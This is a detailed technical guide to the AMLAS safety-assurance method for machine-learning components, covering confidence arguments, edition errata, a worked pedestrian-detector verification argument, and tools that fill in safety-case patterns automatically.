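The two arguments under S1.1 also depend on each other more than the diagram suggests. In the 2025 form, G6.2 is the claim that differences in hardware or software do not compromise the safety requirements. This claim is useful only if the model met those requirements before the change, which G2.1 establishes. No arrow connects the two arguments, so the team should explain the dependency at S1.1, where they meet.

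### Premises and reasons for confidence

The support arrows run from G2.2 through S2.2 to the copies of G5.1, but not to G3.1 or G4.1. The data and learning arguments therefore raise confidence in G2.2, the claim that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements, but are not premises of it.

Because the arguments are joined, a reader can trace the effects of a failure up the diagram. If the detector fails its test for MLR2, G5.1 is false for that requirement. G2.5 and G2.2 are then false too, and G2.1 and G1.1 lose their support.

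By contrast, if every label had an oversized box, as in the DR3 example, the detector could still pass its tests, and every goal between G5.1 and G1.1 would appear to have support. Only G3.6, the claim that the data is accurate, would be false. The mistake would make the test results unreliable, but no arrow leads from G3.6 to those results, so the team would have to work out which ones were affected.

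Developers who kept no log could not support G4.5, G4.6 or G4.7, but their model might still satisfy every requirement. A poor process is therefore a reason to doubt a model, but it does not prove that the model is unsafe.

### Why the two kinds of argument are separate

AMLAS takes this separation from earlier work at York and the University of Virginia. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) reports that safety cases at the time usually put everything into one argument, including anything with "any possible bearing on the safety of the system".

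The resulting arguments were long and rambling. Authors added material just in case it helped and left out necessary parts without anyone noticing. Reviewers struggled to find the weak points, and the connection between a piece of evidence and a hazard was often lost.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose a strict rule that every goal in the safety argument must be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties. Development artefacts, such as test reports, may appear only as solutions or contexts, and the reasons for trusting them go into a confidence argument. An assurance claim point (ACP) marks the inference, context or solution that a confidence argument supports. The two ACPs beside G2.2 mark contexts, so the team has to show that the model and data are the right ones to refer to and are free from flaws.

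#### What a confidence argument should contain

To make a confidence argument in this scheme, the author gives reasons for believing the assertion, identifies the remaining gaps in knowledge (called assurance deficits), and shows that those gaps are acceptable. A gap may be acceptable because evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the safety argument hardly depends on it.

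The paper's example is a hypothetical insulin pump. One deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. The argument for accepting this deficit is that nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and that testing the pump would probably reveal an error in the document.

The AMLAS data pattern mainly covers the reasons for belief. G3.4 to G3.7 claim that the data meets its requirements, but no goal covers the gaps that remain. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to justify any discrepancies in the validation results [S], so the information should exist, but a reader of the diagram could miss it. For the stop-sign detector, a team could add a goal that the use of synthetic heavy rain is acceptable and support it with a test in real rain.

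AMLAS does not follow the strict rule everywhere. The safety argument includes G5.2, a claim about how people carried out the verification, and a confidence argument includes G4.2, a claim about the model's performance. Both claims are useful where they are, but a reviewer cannot assume that an ACP marks every question of trust.

#### How strong the case for separation is

The evidence for the benefits of separating the arguments is modest. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues report from "preliminary experience" that separation made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller, but they do not compare how reviewers perform on separate and combined arguments.

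They also describe limits to the method. Separate confidence arguments are not enough to establish confidence in the whole argument, because several lines of support may share the same weakness, as the copies of G5.2 do. In a large safety case, it may also be impractical to write a confidence argument for every assertion, so they prioritise the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. Leaving out a confidence argument needs care, because the diagram looks equally complete without it.

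Researchers also disagree about whether confidence can be expressed as a number. The 2011 paper uses only qualitative reasoning and leaves quantification to others. Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote it, and Michael Holloway later presented counterexamples to proposed quantification methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). These counterexamples are a reason to be cautious about confidence scores, but they do not count against keeping the two arguments separate.

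### The link to the system's safety case

G1.1 is the top claim in the component's safety case and one of the supporting claims in the car's safety case. The car's safety case also has to support assumption A1.1, that the system safety process has identified the requirements allocated to the component.

York's method for that wider case is SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments). *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative, eight-stage method that identifies safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* places SACE above AMLAS.

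#### How SACE receives an AMLAS argument

Habli and colleagues give a simplified version of the SACE argument. Its top goal is that the AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, inside and outside its defined operating context. The argument then covers hazardous scenarios and the safety requirements that control them, and refines those requirements level by level. The AMLAS scoping argument connects to this argument by relating the model's role to the hazardous scenarios the model could cause.

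For the stop-sign detector, the system argument might begin with the hazard of a car entering a junction without stopping. Engineers would derive a requirement for the car to stop, and then derive the detector's three requirements, SR1 to SR3, from it. G1.1 would support the claim that the detector meets these three requirements. C1.1 and C1.2 have to describe the same environment and architecture as the system argument, or G1.1 could be true only under conditions that do not apply to the car.

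The support for A1.1 is easy to overlook because the safety requirements appear as a context in the SACE argument, and a confidence argument justifies them. A reader who followed only the support arrows from the top of the car's safety case down to the detector's test results would miss the reasons for choosing 95% in SR1. The component team should therefore reference that confidence argument in A1.1.

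#### How the BIG Argument receives one

The BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) Argument places these arguments in a larger structure of modules. The ethics argument at the top covers how benefits and risks fall on different people. One or more system safety arguments, based on SACE, support it. Arguments about each system's AI models support the system safety argument, and they follow AMLAS if the model has a specific purpose. For example, a car with separate detectors for signs and pedestrians could have two AMLAS arguments under one system safety argument.

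If a model builds on a general-purpose model, its safety argument can link to a separate safety argument for that general-purpose model. AMLAS itself does not include such a link.

A team that combines the two needs to check the labels, because Habli and colleagues use G3.1 for the top claim of the AMLAS argument, whereas in AMLAS G3.1 is the claim that the data is sufficient. They also write that the "ML Model" satisfies the allocated requirements, while the AMLAS claim is about the ML component. A team should keep the AMLAS wording, because a claim about the model alone would leave out deployment.

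#### Why the model's results need a limit from above

An example from Habli and colleagues shows what the upward link has to provide. A reinforcement learning model recommends doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden dose change can cause serious harm. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients.

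In Stage 4, the developers responded to the clinical hazard by adding a penalty for large changes and giving the model the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, the figure fell to 8%, which is a clear improvement but still more than twice the clinicians' rate. The developers cannot decide alone whether this is acceptable. The clinical safety analysis has to set a limit in the allocated requirements [E] so that G1.1 has a definite meaning.

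### One failed test traced through the case

Suppose the stop-sign detector scores 0.92 in clear conditions but 0.82 in heavy fog, below the 0.90 that MLR2 requires (all figures are invented). The team decides that MLR2 is correct and that the detector needs more foggy images. It revises the data requirements to specify a minimum number of such images, collects them and trains a new model.

The table lists what the team has to reopen, using the labels of the 2021 guidance.

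| Stage | Artefacts to replace or update | Claims to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | None | G1.1, which has lost its support |
| 2. Requirements | None, but C2.2 and C2.3 must refer to the new model and data | G2.1, G2.2, G2.4 and G2.5 |
| 3. Data | Requirements [L], their justification [M], the data sets [N], [O] and [P], generation log [Q], validation results [S] | G3.1 to G3.7 |
| 4. Learning | Development log [U], model [V], internal test results [X] | G4.1 to G4.3 and G4.5 to G4.7 |
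| 5. Verification | Results [Z], verification log [AA] | Every goal in both copies |
| 6. Deployment | Erroneous behaviour log [DD], integration test results [FF] | G6.1 and every goal beneath it |

A single failed test therefore affects 14 of the 22 artefacts that the project supplies, and five of the six finished arguments. If the detector has not reached Stage 6, the deployment artefacts do not exist yet. If it is already in service, the team has to repeat Stage 6, because Hawkins and colleagues apply the deployment process to updates too.

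The team has to recheck all the data goals, even though the problem was a lack of foggy images, because the new images can contain labelling errors, come from a different camera or change the balance between types of sign. The team also has to replace any verification images that it showed to the developers to explain the failure.

The old result for MLR1 is the easiest item to miss, because the detector passed that test and no arrow connects the result to the failure under MLR2. But the result comes from a model that the team no longer plans to use. The new model might score 0.91 in fog but only 0.89 in clear conditions, which would fail MLR1.

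The argument diagrams show which claims lose support, but the team needs the AMLAS process charts to find which evidence is out of date. These charts list the inputs and outputs of each activity. The data requirements [L] affect the development data [N], which affects the model [V], which affects the verification results [Z]. A simple rule is to review every artefact with a changed input, and then every claim that refers to that artefact.

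#### What could reopen the first two stages

The allocated requirements [E], the ML safety requirements [H] and their validation [J] stay the same only because the team kept MLR2. If the team changed MLR2, it would have to validate the requirement again under G2.3 before collecting new data.

The team might also have to reopen Stage 2 for the new model, even if the requirements stay the same. If the engineers validated MLR1 by simulating a detector with the old model's pattern of errors, the simulation might not apply to the new model. The team should check whether it does before reusing [J].

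Engineers could instead change the car so that it slows down in heavy fog, which would give the detector more time to find each sign. This might avoid retraining, but the system description [C] and probably the allocated requirements [E] would change. Engineers would have to revise the car's safety case and support A1.1 again, and the component team would have to reconsider every stage that depends on [E].

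### The claims that AMLAS leaves undeveloped

The table shows the elements that still lack support after a team has supplied every artefact that AMLAS lists. G6.3 and G6.5 have their 2021 meanings, and G6.4 comes from the 2025 paper.

| Element | What the team still has to provide |
|---|---|
| S2.2, types of requirement | A goal and an argument for any type other than performance and robustness |
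| S5.1, verification approach | An argument and evidence for any method other than testing and formal verification |
| G5.6, the test platform represents the operational one | The whole argument |
| G5.8, the formal model represents the real model and its environment | The whole argument |
| G6.3, the requirements remain satisfied in operation | Evidence of behaviour in service (G6.7), of monitoring (G6.8) and of a safe response to errors (G6.9) |
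| G6.5, the simulation represents the real system | Evidence about the simulator, if the team uses one |
| G6.4, a through-life process manages violated assumptions | Evidence that the process works |

The table leaves out the support for A1.1 and the confidence arguments for the contexts of G1.1 because the AMLAS diagrams do not mark either as undeveloped.

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, a later York paper, offers a way to connect the missing argument for the claims about operation. It proposes a separate argument for safety in service, linked to the design-time argument at marked "operational claim points". A team could put one of these points beside G6.3 or G6.4 to show where evidence from the road belongs in the case.

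The number of open goals in Stage 5 also grows with the number of requirements. If the team uses both testing and formal verification for MLR1 and MLR2, it must support two copies of G5.6 and two of G5.8. One comparison of the test computer with the car's computer may support both copies of G5.6 if the tests ran on the same platform. The copies of G5.8 may need different arguments, because a formal model that represents fog well enough for one property may leave out something that matters for another.

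## Filling in a pattern step by step

For each pattern, Hawkins and colleagues list the input documents and the resulting argument, but they do not specify the order of the steps between them. The table gives one workable order.

| Step | Input | Output | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the edition | The published texts of AMLAS | A named edition and a list of corrected identifiers | Mixing labels from two editions |
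| 2. Bind the placeholders | The pattern and the project's documents | A binding table that gives each artefact a name and a version | Citing a document without its version |
| 3. Expand the branches | The ML safety requirements [H] | One copy of the verification argument for each requirement | Copying the branch while the requirements are still too vague to test |
| 4. Decide the choices | The copies and the verification plan | A decision for each copy | Making one decision and pasting it into every copy |
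| 5. Write the justifications | The decisions and the reasons for them | Text for every J element | Describing what the team did, but not why it was enough |
| 6. Develop or flag the rest | Every element that still lacks support | A new sub-argument, or a visible diamond with an owner and a date | Deleting the diamond because the wording looks complete |
| 7. Check and review | The filled-in argument and the binding table | A list of faults, then a corrected argument | Stopping once no curly brackets remain |

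### Fixing the edition and its identifiers

The first step is to settle the identifiers, because every later step depends on them. The binding table uses the artefact letters as keys, and reviewers refer to goals by number. Five of the letters changed meaning between the two published forms of Stage 6.

| Letter | 2021 guidance | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| [DD] | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |
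| [EE] | Operational scenarios | Deployment platform specification |
| [FF] | Integration test results | Deployment validation report |
| [GG] | Deployment argument pattern | Integration test plan |
| [HH] | Deployment argument | Integration test results |

Suppose a team builds its binding table from the 2021 guidance and then switches to the 2025 diagram. Solution Sn6.3 in that diagram cites [HH] for the test results, but the team's table lists [HH] as the finished deployment argument, so the argument would be used as evidence for itself.

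Both texts also contain slips. The team should correct these before it binds anything.

| Where | Printed | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Activity 17, inputs | [BB], [AA], [Z], [P] | [GG], with [DD], [EE] and [FF] |
| 2021, Activity 17, output | [CC] | [HH] |
| 2021, Activity 16, integration test results | (W) | [FF] |
| 2021, Activity 11, internal test data | [H] | [O] |
| 2021, Activity 11, selected model | [M] | [V] |
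| 2021, notes on G5.1 and S5.1, verification | Activity 6 | Activity 13 |
| 2025, data pattern | G2.2, G2.3, J2.2 | G3.2, G3.3, J3.1 |
| 2025, verification pattern, second reference to [AA] | Sn5.1 | Sn5.4 |
| 2025, deployment pattern, hardware specification in C6.4 | [DD] | [EE] |
| 2025, Stage 4 process diagram, title of [N] | Allocated safety requirements | Development data |

The error in Activity 17, which covers the deployment argument, is only in the paragraph describing the activity. In their diagram of the Stage 6 process, Hawkins and colleagues show pattern [GG] as the activity's input and argument [HH] as its output, and their lists of inputs and outputs for the stage match the diagram.

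The figure for the 2025 data pattern itself contains a numbering error. Paterson and colleagues number the goals around the two sub-goals G3.1 and G3.4 to G3.7, so the sub-goals should be G3.2 and G3.3. The requirements pattern already has a G2.2, and an assurance claim point beside it leads to the data argument, which contains another G2.2. The argument then appears to loop back on itself, which GSN forbids.

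York's website does not resolve either problem. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page for the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, gives 2022 as the launch year, although version 1 of the guidance is dated February 2021. In autumn 2025, neither that page nor the Centre's download page listed any corrections. A team should therefore record the version and date printed in its own copy, keep that copy with the safety case, and check its Activity 17 against the Stage 6 diagram.

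### Gaps for references and gaps for arguments

Curly brackets don't reliably show how much work remains. In the 2021 guidance, 12 of the verification pattern's 18 elements contain brackets. The six without brackets include G5.6 and G5.8, the two claims for which the developer has to construct the whole argument.

The brackets also make different kinds of gap look alike. The team can fill "{Test Results}" in Sn5.2 with the name of a results file, but the bracketed request for a justification in J5.1 requires them to give reasons.

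A gap needs an argument if a reviewer could still reasonably disagree with the entry after confirming that the cited document exists and is the right version. Otherwise, a reference is enough. Contexts and solutions usually need a reference, while justifications and undeveloped goals need an argument.

Some gaps are unmarked. G5.2 refers to "the MLM" (machine-learnt model) and G5.6 to the "test platform". The team should replace these generic phrases with a particular model version and a particular computer. G5.9 has a closing bracket after "operating environment" but no opening one. Treating the phrase as a placeholder is safer, because the claim depends on which version of the environment description [B] applies.

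### The pedestrian detector's requirements

This small example applies the requirements and verification patterns to the pedestrian detector from the 2021 guidance, which has to locate people at a crossing from 50 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues give the detector two performance requirements and two robustness requirements. The short names in the table are invented, and so are the limits in the last column, except for the 5 pixels and the 93%.

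| Name | Requirement in the guidance | What a verifier would have to guess | A version that can be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | Find the position of "the specified feature" in each frame to within 5 pixels | Which feature, and whether one bad frame means failure | In 95% of frames, the lowest visible point of each person is within 5 pixels sideways of its true position |
| PRES | Identify any person in "the defined area" with an accuracy of at least 0.93 | Where the area ends, and what counts as accuracy | Detect at least 93% of people in the marked crossing zone, and report a person in at most 2% of frames where the zone is empty |
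| LIGHT | Perform "as required" in the defined range of lighting | Which requirements apply, and what the range is | Meet POS and PRES separately in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights on rural roads and under street lighting |
| POSE | Identify a person whatever their pose | Which poses, and how often the detector may fail | Detect at least 93% of people in each of 40 combinations of posture and direction |

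A team that copied the loose wording into [H] would have four requirements that nobody could verify as written. The wording is not a fault in the method, because examples only illustrate a point under the guidance's conventions.

LIGHT and POSE are incomplete because they contain no numbers. POS and PRES contain numbers but cannot be tested until those numbers have a definite meaning.

#### Why 0.93 is not enough for PRES

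Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose the verifiers test the detector on 10,000 frames, 500 of which show a person in the crossing zone. A detector that always reports an empty zone would be right in the other 9,500 frames, so its accuracy would be 0.95 and it would satisfy PRES without ever finding a pedestrian. It would also satisfy PRES on any test set where people appear in at most 7% of frames. The testable version avoids this by setting separate limits for missed people and false reports.

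#### What 5 pixels mean on the road

POS sets its limit in pixels, but the allocated requirement concerns a position on the road. If the camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, a sideways error of 5 pixels shifts the estimated position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by about 15 centimetres.

A vertical error of 5 pixels is much more serious if the car estimates distance from where the person's feet appear. At 50 metres, the feet are about 47 pixels below the horizon. If the detector places them 5 pixels too high, the car will estimate a distance of about 56 metres. If it places them 5 pixels too low, the estimate will be about 45 metres.

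In a separate labelling example, Hawkins and colleagues require every pedestrian's estimated position to be within 50 centimetres of the true position. The sideways error would easily fall within that limit. To keep the distance error within it too, the detector would have to locate the pedestrian's feet to within about half a pixel, which is more precise than people can label reliably.

The team therefore cannot finish POS without knowing how the car measures distance. If the car uses radar, POS needs to limit only the sideways error, but it then depends on an assumption about the radar. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to state such assumptions explicitly, either in the description of the environment or as additional safety requirements, which some industries call derived safety requirements. The derived requirement for the radar could be that it measures distance to within 50 centimetres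 at 50 metres.

### The binding table

Rewording the requirements produces a new version of [H], so the team has to validate the requirements again before binding anything to [H]. The table shows the result for the requirements pattern and for the test leg of the verification pattern. The document names and version numbers are invented.

| Element | Letter | Bound to | What the reference leaves open |
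|---|---|---|---|
| C2.1 | [H] | PD-REQ, version 2.0 | Whether the four requirements capture the allocated one (J2.1 and G2.3) |
| C2.2 | [V] | PedNet, version 4.1, with a checksum of its weights | Whether the developers produced the model properly (learning argument) |
| C2.3 | [N], [O], [P] | PD-DEV 5.0, PD-INT 2.0 and PD-VER 3.0 | Whether the data is good enough (data argument) |
| C2.4 | [H] | PD-REQ 2.0, entries POS and PRES | Nothing further |
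| C2.5 | [H] | PD-REQ 2.0, entries LIGHT and POSE | Nothing further |
| Sn2.1 | [J] | PD-VAL 2.0, expert review of PD-REQ 2.0 | Whether a review was a good enough method (J2.2) |
| C5.1 | [P] | The part of PD-VER 3.0 used for each requirement | Whether that part is difficult enough (G5.9) |
| Sn5.1 | [AA] | PD-LOG 1.3, section 2, on independence | Whether the separation was strict enough |
| Sn5.2 | [Z] | One results file for each requirement | Whether the test computer matches the car's (G5.6) |
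| Sn5.4 | [AA] | PD-LOG 1.3, section 4, on the choice of tests | Whether a reviewer accepts the reasons in it |
| J2.1, J2.2, J5.1 | None | Text that the team writes | Everything, since there is no document to cite |

Version numbers matter most where one document depends on another. PD-VAL 2.0 supports G2.3 only if the experts reviewed version 2.0 of the requirements. If they reviewed version 1.0, which had the original wording of PRES, the diagram would still look complete, but the evidence would concern a different requirement.

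The team should also state what each number means. Paterson and colleagues suggest filling in C1.2 with "System and architecture report 2.04", but a reader cannot tell whether 2.04 is the report's number or its version. For the model, a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) is safer than a name, because the checksum changes whenever the weights change.

Sn5.1 and Sn5.4 both cite the verification log. The tests and the reasons for them belong under G5.9, and the measures that kept the data from the developers belong under G5.2. Binding each solution to its own section of the log makes it clear when either section is missing.

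The data sets need an argument as well as a reference. Suppose the team builds PD-DEV from JAAD, an open data set of pedestrians near roads that Hawkins and colleagues use as an example of development data. They consider its labelling and range of poses extensive, but point out that it covers a limited range of crossing types. Citing JAAD fills the gap in C2.3, but the team still has to argue, in the data argument, that the crossings in it are similar enough to those the car will meet.

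### Expanding the branches

With four requirements, this detector needs four copies of the verification argument. Their labels carry the short names, as in G5.1-PRES and G5.1-POSE.

The wording of LIGHT affects this count. It now covers two measures in four lighting conditions, so one copy holds eight results. The team could split LIGHT into one requirement for position and another for presence, which would make five copies. Splitting makes it easier to see which claim has failed, but keeping one copy makes the safety case shorter. If the team keeps one copy, it has to state that all eight results must pass, or someone might average them.

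Expansion also shows whether the test plan is realistic. To be 95% confident that the detector finds at least 93% of people in one combination of posture and direction, verifiers must test it on images of 42 different people without a miss. POSE has 40 combinations, so the plan needs at least 1,680 images. The original wording sets no limit on the number of poses, so no test plan could cover them all.

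With testing alone, each copy has 12 elements. The team can write G5.2, its evidence Sn5.1, and G5.6 once and reuse them, as long as all the tests used the same computer and the same verifiers. The other nine elements need their own text in each copy.

### Choices and justifications

At S5.1, the team must choose verification methods separately for each copy. Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement, so the team must still verify POSE even if it has a strong proof for LIGHT.

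For PRES, the team chooses testing alone. LIGHT is a better candidate for a second method because a tool can vary brightness smoothly. Hawkins and colleagues describe "contextual mutators", which alter an image in physically meaningful ways. Their example adds blur, as dirt on a lens would, to find out how much a network can tolerate. The team could darken its images in the same way. This would still be testing, but it could show the light level at which the detector begins to fail.

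A useful justification gives the decision, the reason for it, the main alternative and what the decision leaves uncovered. For POS, J2.1 could read:

*The limit of 5 pixels applies only to sideways error, where it equals about 15 centimetres at 50 metres. The team considered a limit on vertical error and rejected it, because half a pixel of error would already put the distance wrong by 50 centimetres. The car measures distance by radar instead, and the system safety process is responsible for the radar's accuracy.*

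A reviewer can check the arithmetic, question the radar or object to the 15 centimetres, but would have nothing to test if the box contained only a statement that experts chose a suitable limit.

J2.2 should likewise state why an expert review was enough without a simulation, for example because the experts could compare every limit with a calculation like the one for POS.

### One copy written out

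The table contains the whole verification argument for PRES. The document names and test results are invented. The verifiers took one frame from each of 5,000 separate approaches to a crossing, at a distance of 50 metres. The zone contained one person in 2,000 of the frames and nobody in the other 3,000.

| Element | Filled-in text |
|---|---|
| G5.1-PRES | PedNet 4.1 satisfies requirement PRES in PD-REQ 2.0 |
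| G5.2-PRES | The verification of PedNet 4.1 was independent of its development |
| Sn5.1-PRES [AA] | PD-LOG 1.3, section 2: verifiers' names, data access records and every earlier attempt |
| S5.1-PRES | Argument over testing |
| J5.1-PRES | PRES limits how often the model errs across many scenes, and tests on a sample of scenes can estimate that rate. The team left out a proof of local robustness because it would cover only small pixel changes in individual images |
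| G5.3-PRES | PedNet 4.1 satisfies PRES on the test data |
| C5.1-PRES [P] | PD-VER 3.0, subset PRES: 5,000 frames |
| G5.5-PRES | The test results show that PedNet 4.1 satisfies PRES |
| Sn5.2-PRES [Z] | Results file PD-TEST-PRES 1.0: 1,896 of 2,000 people detected; false reports in 42 of 3,000 empty frames |
| G5.6-PRES | The test workstation is sufficiently representative of the car's processor. **Undeveloped.** Owner: deployment lead. Due before Stage 6 |
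| G5.9-PRES | The 5,000 frames are sufficient to verify the intent of PRES in the environment described in PD-ENV 1.4 |
| Sn5.4-PRES [AA] | PD-LOG 1.3, section 4: reasons for the choice of crossings, times of day and weather |

The detector found 94.8% of the people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 93.8% to 95.8%. It gave false reports in 1.4% of the empty frames, with an interval of about 1.0% to 1.8%. Both intervals are entirely within the limits in PRES, so the results support G5.5.

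C5.1 cites a subset because Hawkins and colleagues expect the test data for each requirement to be only part of the verification data. The subset for POSE would contain far more people crouching, running or using wheelchairs. If all four copies cited all of PD-VER 3.0, a reader could not tell which images were used to test each requirement.

### Developing or flagging what remains

G5.6 is still open in the PRES copy. G5.3 depends on G5.5, G5.6 and G5.9 together, so neither G5.3 nor G5.1 has full support yet, and the good test result is provisional. The diamond on G5.6 marks the gap, and the owner and date show who will close it and when.

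The team could close it by running the same 5,000 frames on the car's processor and checking that few answers change and that the totals stay within the limits in PRES. To cover the other three copies, the team would also have to add those copies' test images and check box positions for POS.

The team also needs to decide whether to keep the diamonds on S2.2 and S5.1. Here it adds no other type of requirement or verification method, so it can remove both diamonds. It should first check that no safety-related requirement is missing, such as a need for a human driver to understand the detector's warnings.

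### Checking and reviewing the result

The first set of checks is mechanical:

- No curly brackets remain, and every generic phrase names a particular model, data set or platform.
- Every artefact letter leads to a document that exists in the stated version.
- Every results file names the model version in C2.2.
- The number of copies equals the number of requirements in C2.4 and C2.5.
- Every remaining diamond has an owner and a date.

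The team can also usefully list every statement in the guidance that contains the word "shall" and record which artefact meets it, because Hawkins and colleagues use the word only for required elements. The University of York's tool for Microsoft Visio helps with some of this bookkeeping. It has an artefact tracker that, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, shows users how much they have left to do.

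Mechanical checks confirm only that the references work, so someone outside the team has to read the documents to judge whether the evidence supports the claims. One effective method is for this reviewer to start with the evidence, write down what it shows, and only then read the goal above it.

Suppose a reviewer opens PD-TEST-PRES and finds that the 2,000 frames with people came from only 200 approaches, ten nearly identical frames from each. Every reference in the table would still work, and the detection rate would still be 94.8%. But if the detector gave the same answer for all ten frames of an approach, the test would contain only 200 independent results. The confidence interval would widen to about 92% to 98%, which includes rates below the 93% limit. The verifiers would need footage of more approaches before G5.5-PRES had enough support.

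## Filling in patterns with software and language models

The binding table for the pedestrian detector lists elements, artefacts and versions in a regular form, so a program could do much of the copying. It would need exact rules for what counts as a correct instance of a pattern. Denney and Pai supplied such rules in *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* (2013).

### Patterns as typed graphs

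Denney and Pai define a pattern as a graph with seven components, ⟨N, l, t, p, m, c, →⟩. N is the set of nodes and → is the set of links. For each node, l gives its type (such as goal or strategy), t gives its text, and p gives any parameter, meaning a placeholder and the type of value that may fill it. For each link, m gives the permitted number of copies and c gives the number of alternatives to choose. Nodes with a parameter are data nodes, and the rest are boilerplate that the program copies unchanged.

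The program can make a pattern more concrete by replacing a parameter with a value of the right type, settling a choice, replacing a repeated link with a permitted number of copies, or unfolding a loop. The formal meaning of a pattern is the set of all finished arguments that these steps can produce, and a correct instance is any member of that set.

Denney and Pai also require that a repeated branch lead to a data node, so that each copy exists because of some data, and that a loop have a way out. The AMLAS patterns have no loops, but Denney and Pai's example has one. It divides a requirement into lower-level requirements and then applies the same pattern to each of them.

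One of their structural rules conflicts with AMLAS. They do not allow one goal to support another directly, although GSN does. In the AMLAS verification pattern, G5.5, G5.6 and G5.9 directly support G5.3, so a team would have to insert a strategy between them and G5.3 before using the algorithm.

### One fragment filled from a table

The algorithm takes a pattern and a table of values as input. Each column corresponds to a data node. Each row starts either at the top goal or at a node from an earlier row, which Denney and Pai call a join point. The table must stay within the permitted number of copies, and a node can have a value only if the data nodes above it also have values.

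For each value in each row, the algorithm creates a node, adds the boilerplate between that node and the data node above it, and connects them. It repeats boilerplate only below a repeated link.

The example below is a simplified AMLAS fragment for two of the pedestrian detector's requirements, POS (position) and PRES (presence). SA is the extra strategy that the structural rule requires, and the link from SA to G5.1 has the range "one or more".

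| Element | Text in the pattern | Values in the table | Copies in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2.4 | {Model} satisfies its performance requirements | PedNet 4.1 | 1 |
| SA | Argument over each performance requirement | None (boilerplate) | 1 |
| G5.1 | The model satisfies {requirement} | POS, PRES | 2 |
| S5.1 | Argument over testing | None (boilerplate) | 2 |
| G5.5 | The test results show that the model satisfies the requirement | None (boilerplate) | 2 |
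| Sn5.2 | {Test results} | PD-TEST-POS 1.0, PD-TEST-PRES 1.0 | 2 |

The algorithm returns an argument with ten nodes. Denney and Pai state without proof that the result is always a correct instance if the pattern and the table meet their conditions.

Correctness in this sense is a weak guarantee. The range "one or more" also permits a single branch, so if someone forgot to enter PRES in the table, the algorithm would return a correct instance without it. Denney and Pai also leave out any data node that has no value, so missing evidence can go unmarked in the diagram. They mention that such nodes could instead be kept and marked as unfinished, which would suit AMLAS much better. Their definitions also omit the undeveloped diamond, although they describe adding it as straightforward. Without the diamond, G5.6 would appear as an ordinary goal with nothing beneath it.

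Denney and Pai later built the algorithm into AdvoCATE, a NASA toolset for assurance cases that lets users fill in a pattern interactively or automatically. In *Tool support for assurance case development*, they report that they and their colleagues have used AdvoCATE in real safety projects for unmanned aircraft.

### The same fragment filled from design models

Someone still has to fill in the table by hand. In *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* (2015), Hawkins, Habli and colleagues remove that step by taking the values directly from the project's engineering models. A weaving model links each placeholder, which they call a role, to a type of element in the engineering models and records how those models relate to each other.

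For the fragment above, a weaving model could link {requirement} to every entry marked "performance" in the requirements file, and {test results} to the records in a results database. Another link would match each record to the requirement it tests, using the requirement listed in the record. The program then finds each role in the pattern, looks up its source in the weaving model, extracts the values and writes the argument. It finds two performance requirements, so it creates two branches.

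If the team added a third performance requirement, the program would create a third branch on its next run. If that requirement had no test results yet, the program would leave Sn5.2 uninstantiated for an analyst to investigate. This makes a requirement harder to forget than with a hand-typed table, provided the requirements file is complete.

Hawkins and colleagues demonstrate the method on a controller that encrypts messages between two networks. The design's security depends on two trusted components. One encrypts the message content, and the other lets only valid routing headers through unencrypted. The pattern repeats a branch for each trusted component, and the program reads the components from a formal description of the software architecture.

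They hope that such links will counter what practitioners call "cartoon arguments", which follow a common pattern but lack detail about the actual system. Their evidence is one small example, and they leave tests on industrial systems to later work. In a companion paper, *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation*, three of them stress the need to capture the dependencies between models completely and correctly. A wrong link would put the wrong evidence into every argument the program generated.

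GSN cannot express instantiation rules, according to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019). The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an international standard for representing assurance cases as data, has an element for them. A program can apply a rule only if it is written in a formal language, so a person has to apply any rule written in ordinary English.

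### Tools that hold and update the argument

York's AMLAS Tool stores the patterns as Microsoft Visio shapes with data attached. When a user fills in an artefact such as [H], the tool adds the entry to every argument that cites that artefact. When the user sets the number of performance and robustness requirements, the tool creates matching copies of the verification argument.

According to the University of York's user guide, the tool removes an element's curly brackets and triangle as soon as the user changes the placeholder text or attaches a file. This applies to justifications too, so changing even one word in J5.1 would make it look finished. The guide describes no check on whether an attached file has changed since the user linked it. The only release on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page for the tool is version 1, which predates the 2025 form of the deployment pattern.

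Updating matters because one change can affect many artefacts. In the stop-sign example, a single failed fog test affected 14. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) automate the tracing of such effects for a self-parking car. Their pattern for the car's object detector draws on AMLAS, among other work, and has goals for data, model, verification and run-time assurance.

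In the Evidential Tool Bus, each goal is a rule in Datalog, a logic programming language, and holds when all its sub-goals hold. The lowest rules call engineering tools such as OpenSBT, which searches simulated driving scenarios for failures. If the requirements change, the tool bus first reruns the four goals that use them directly, including the top goal. It reruns the goals that depend on them indirectly only if the first round changed one of their inputs.

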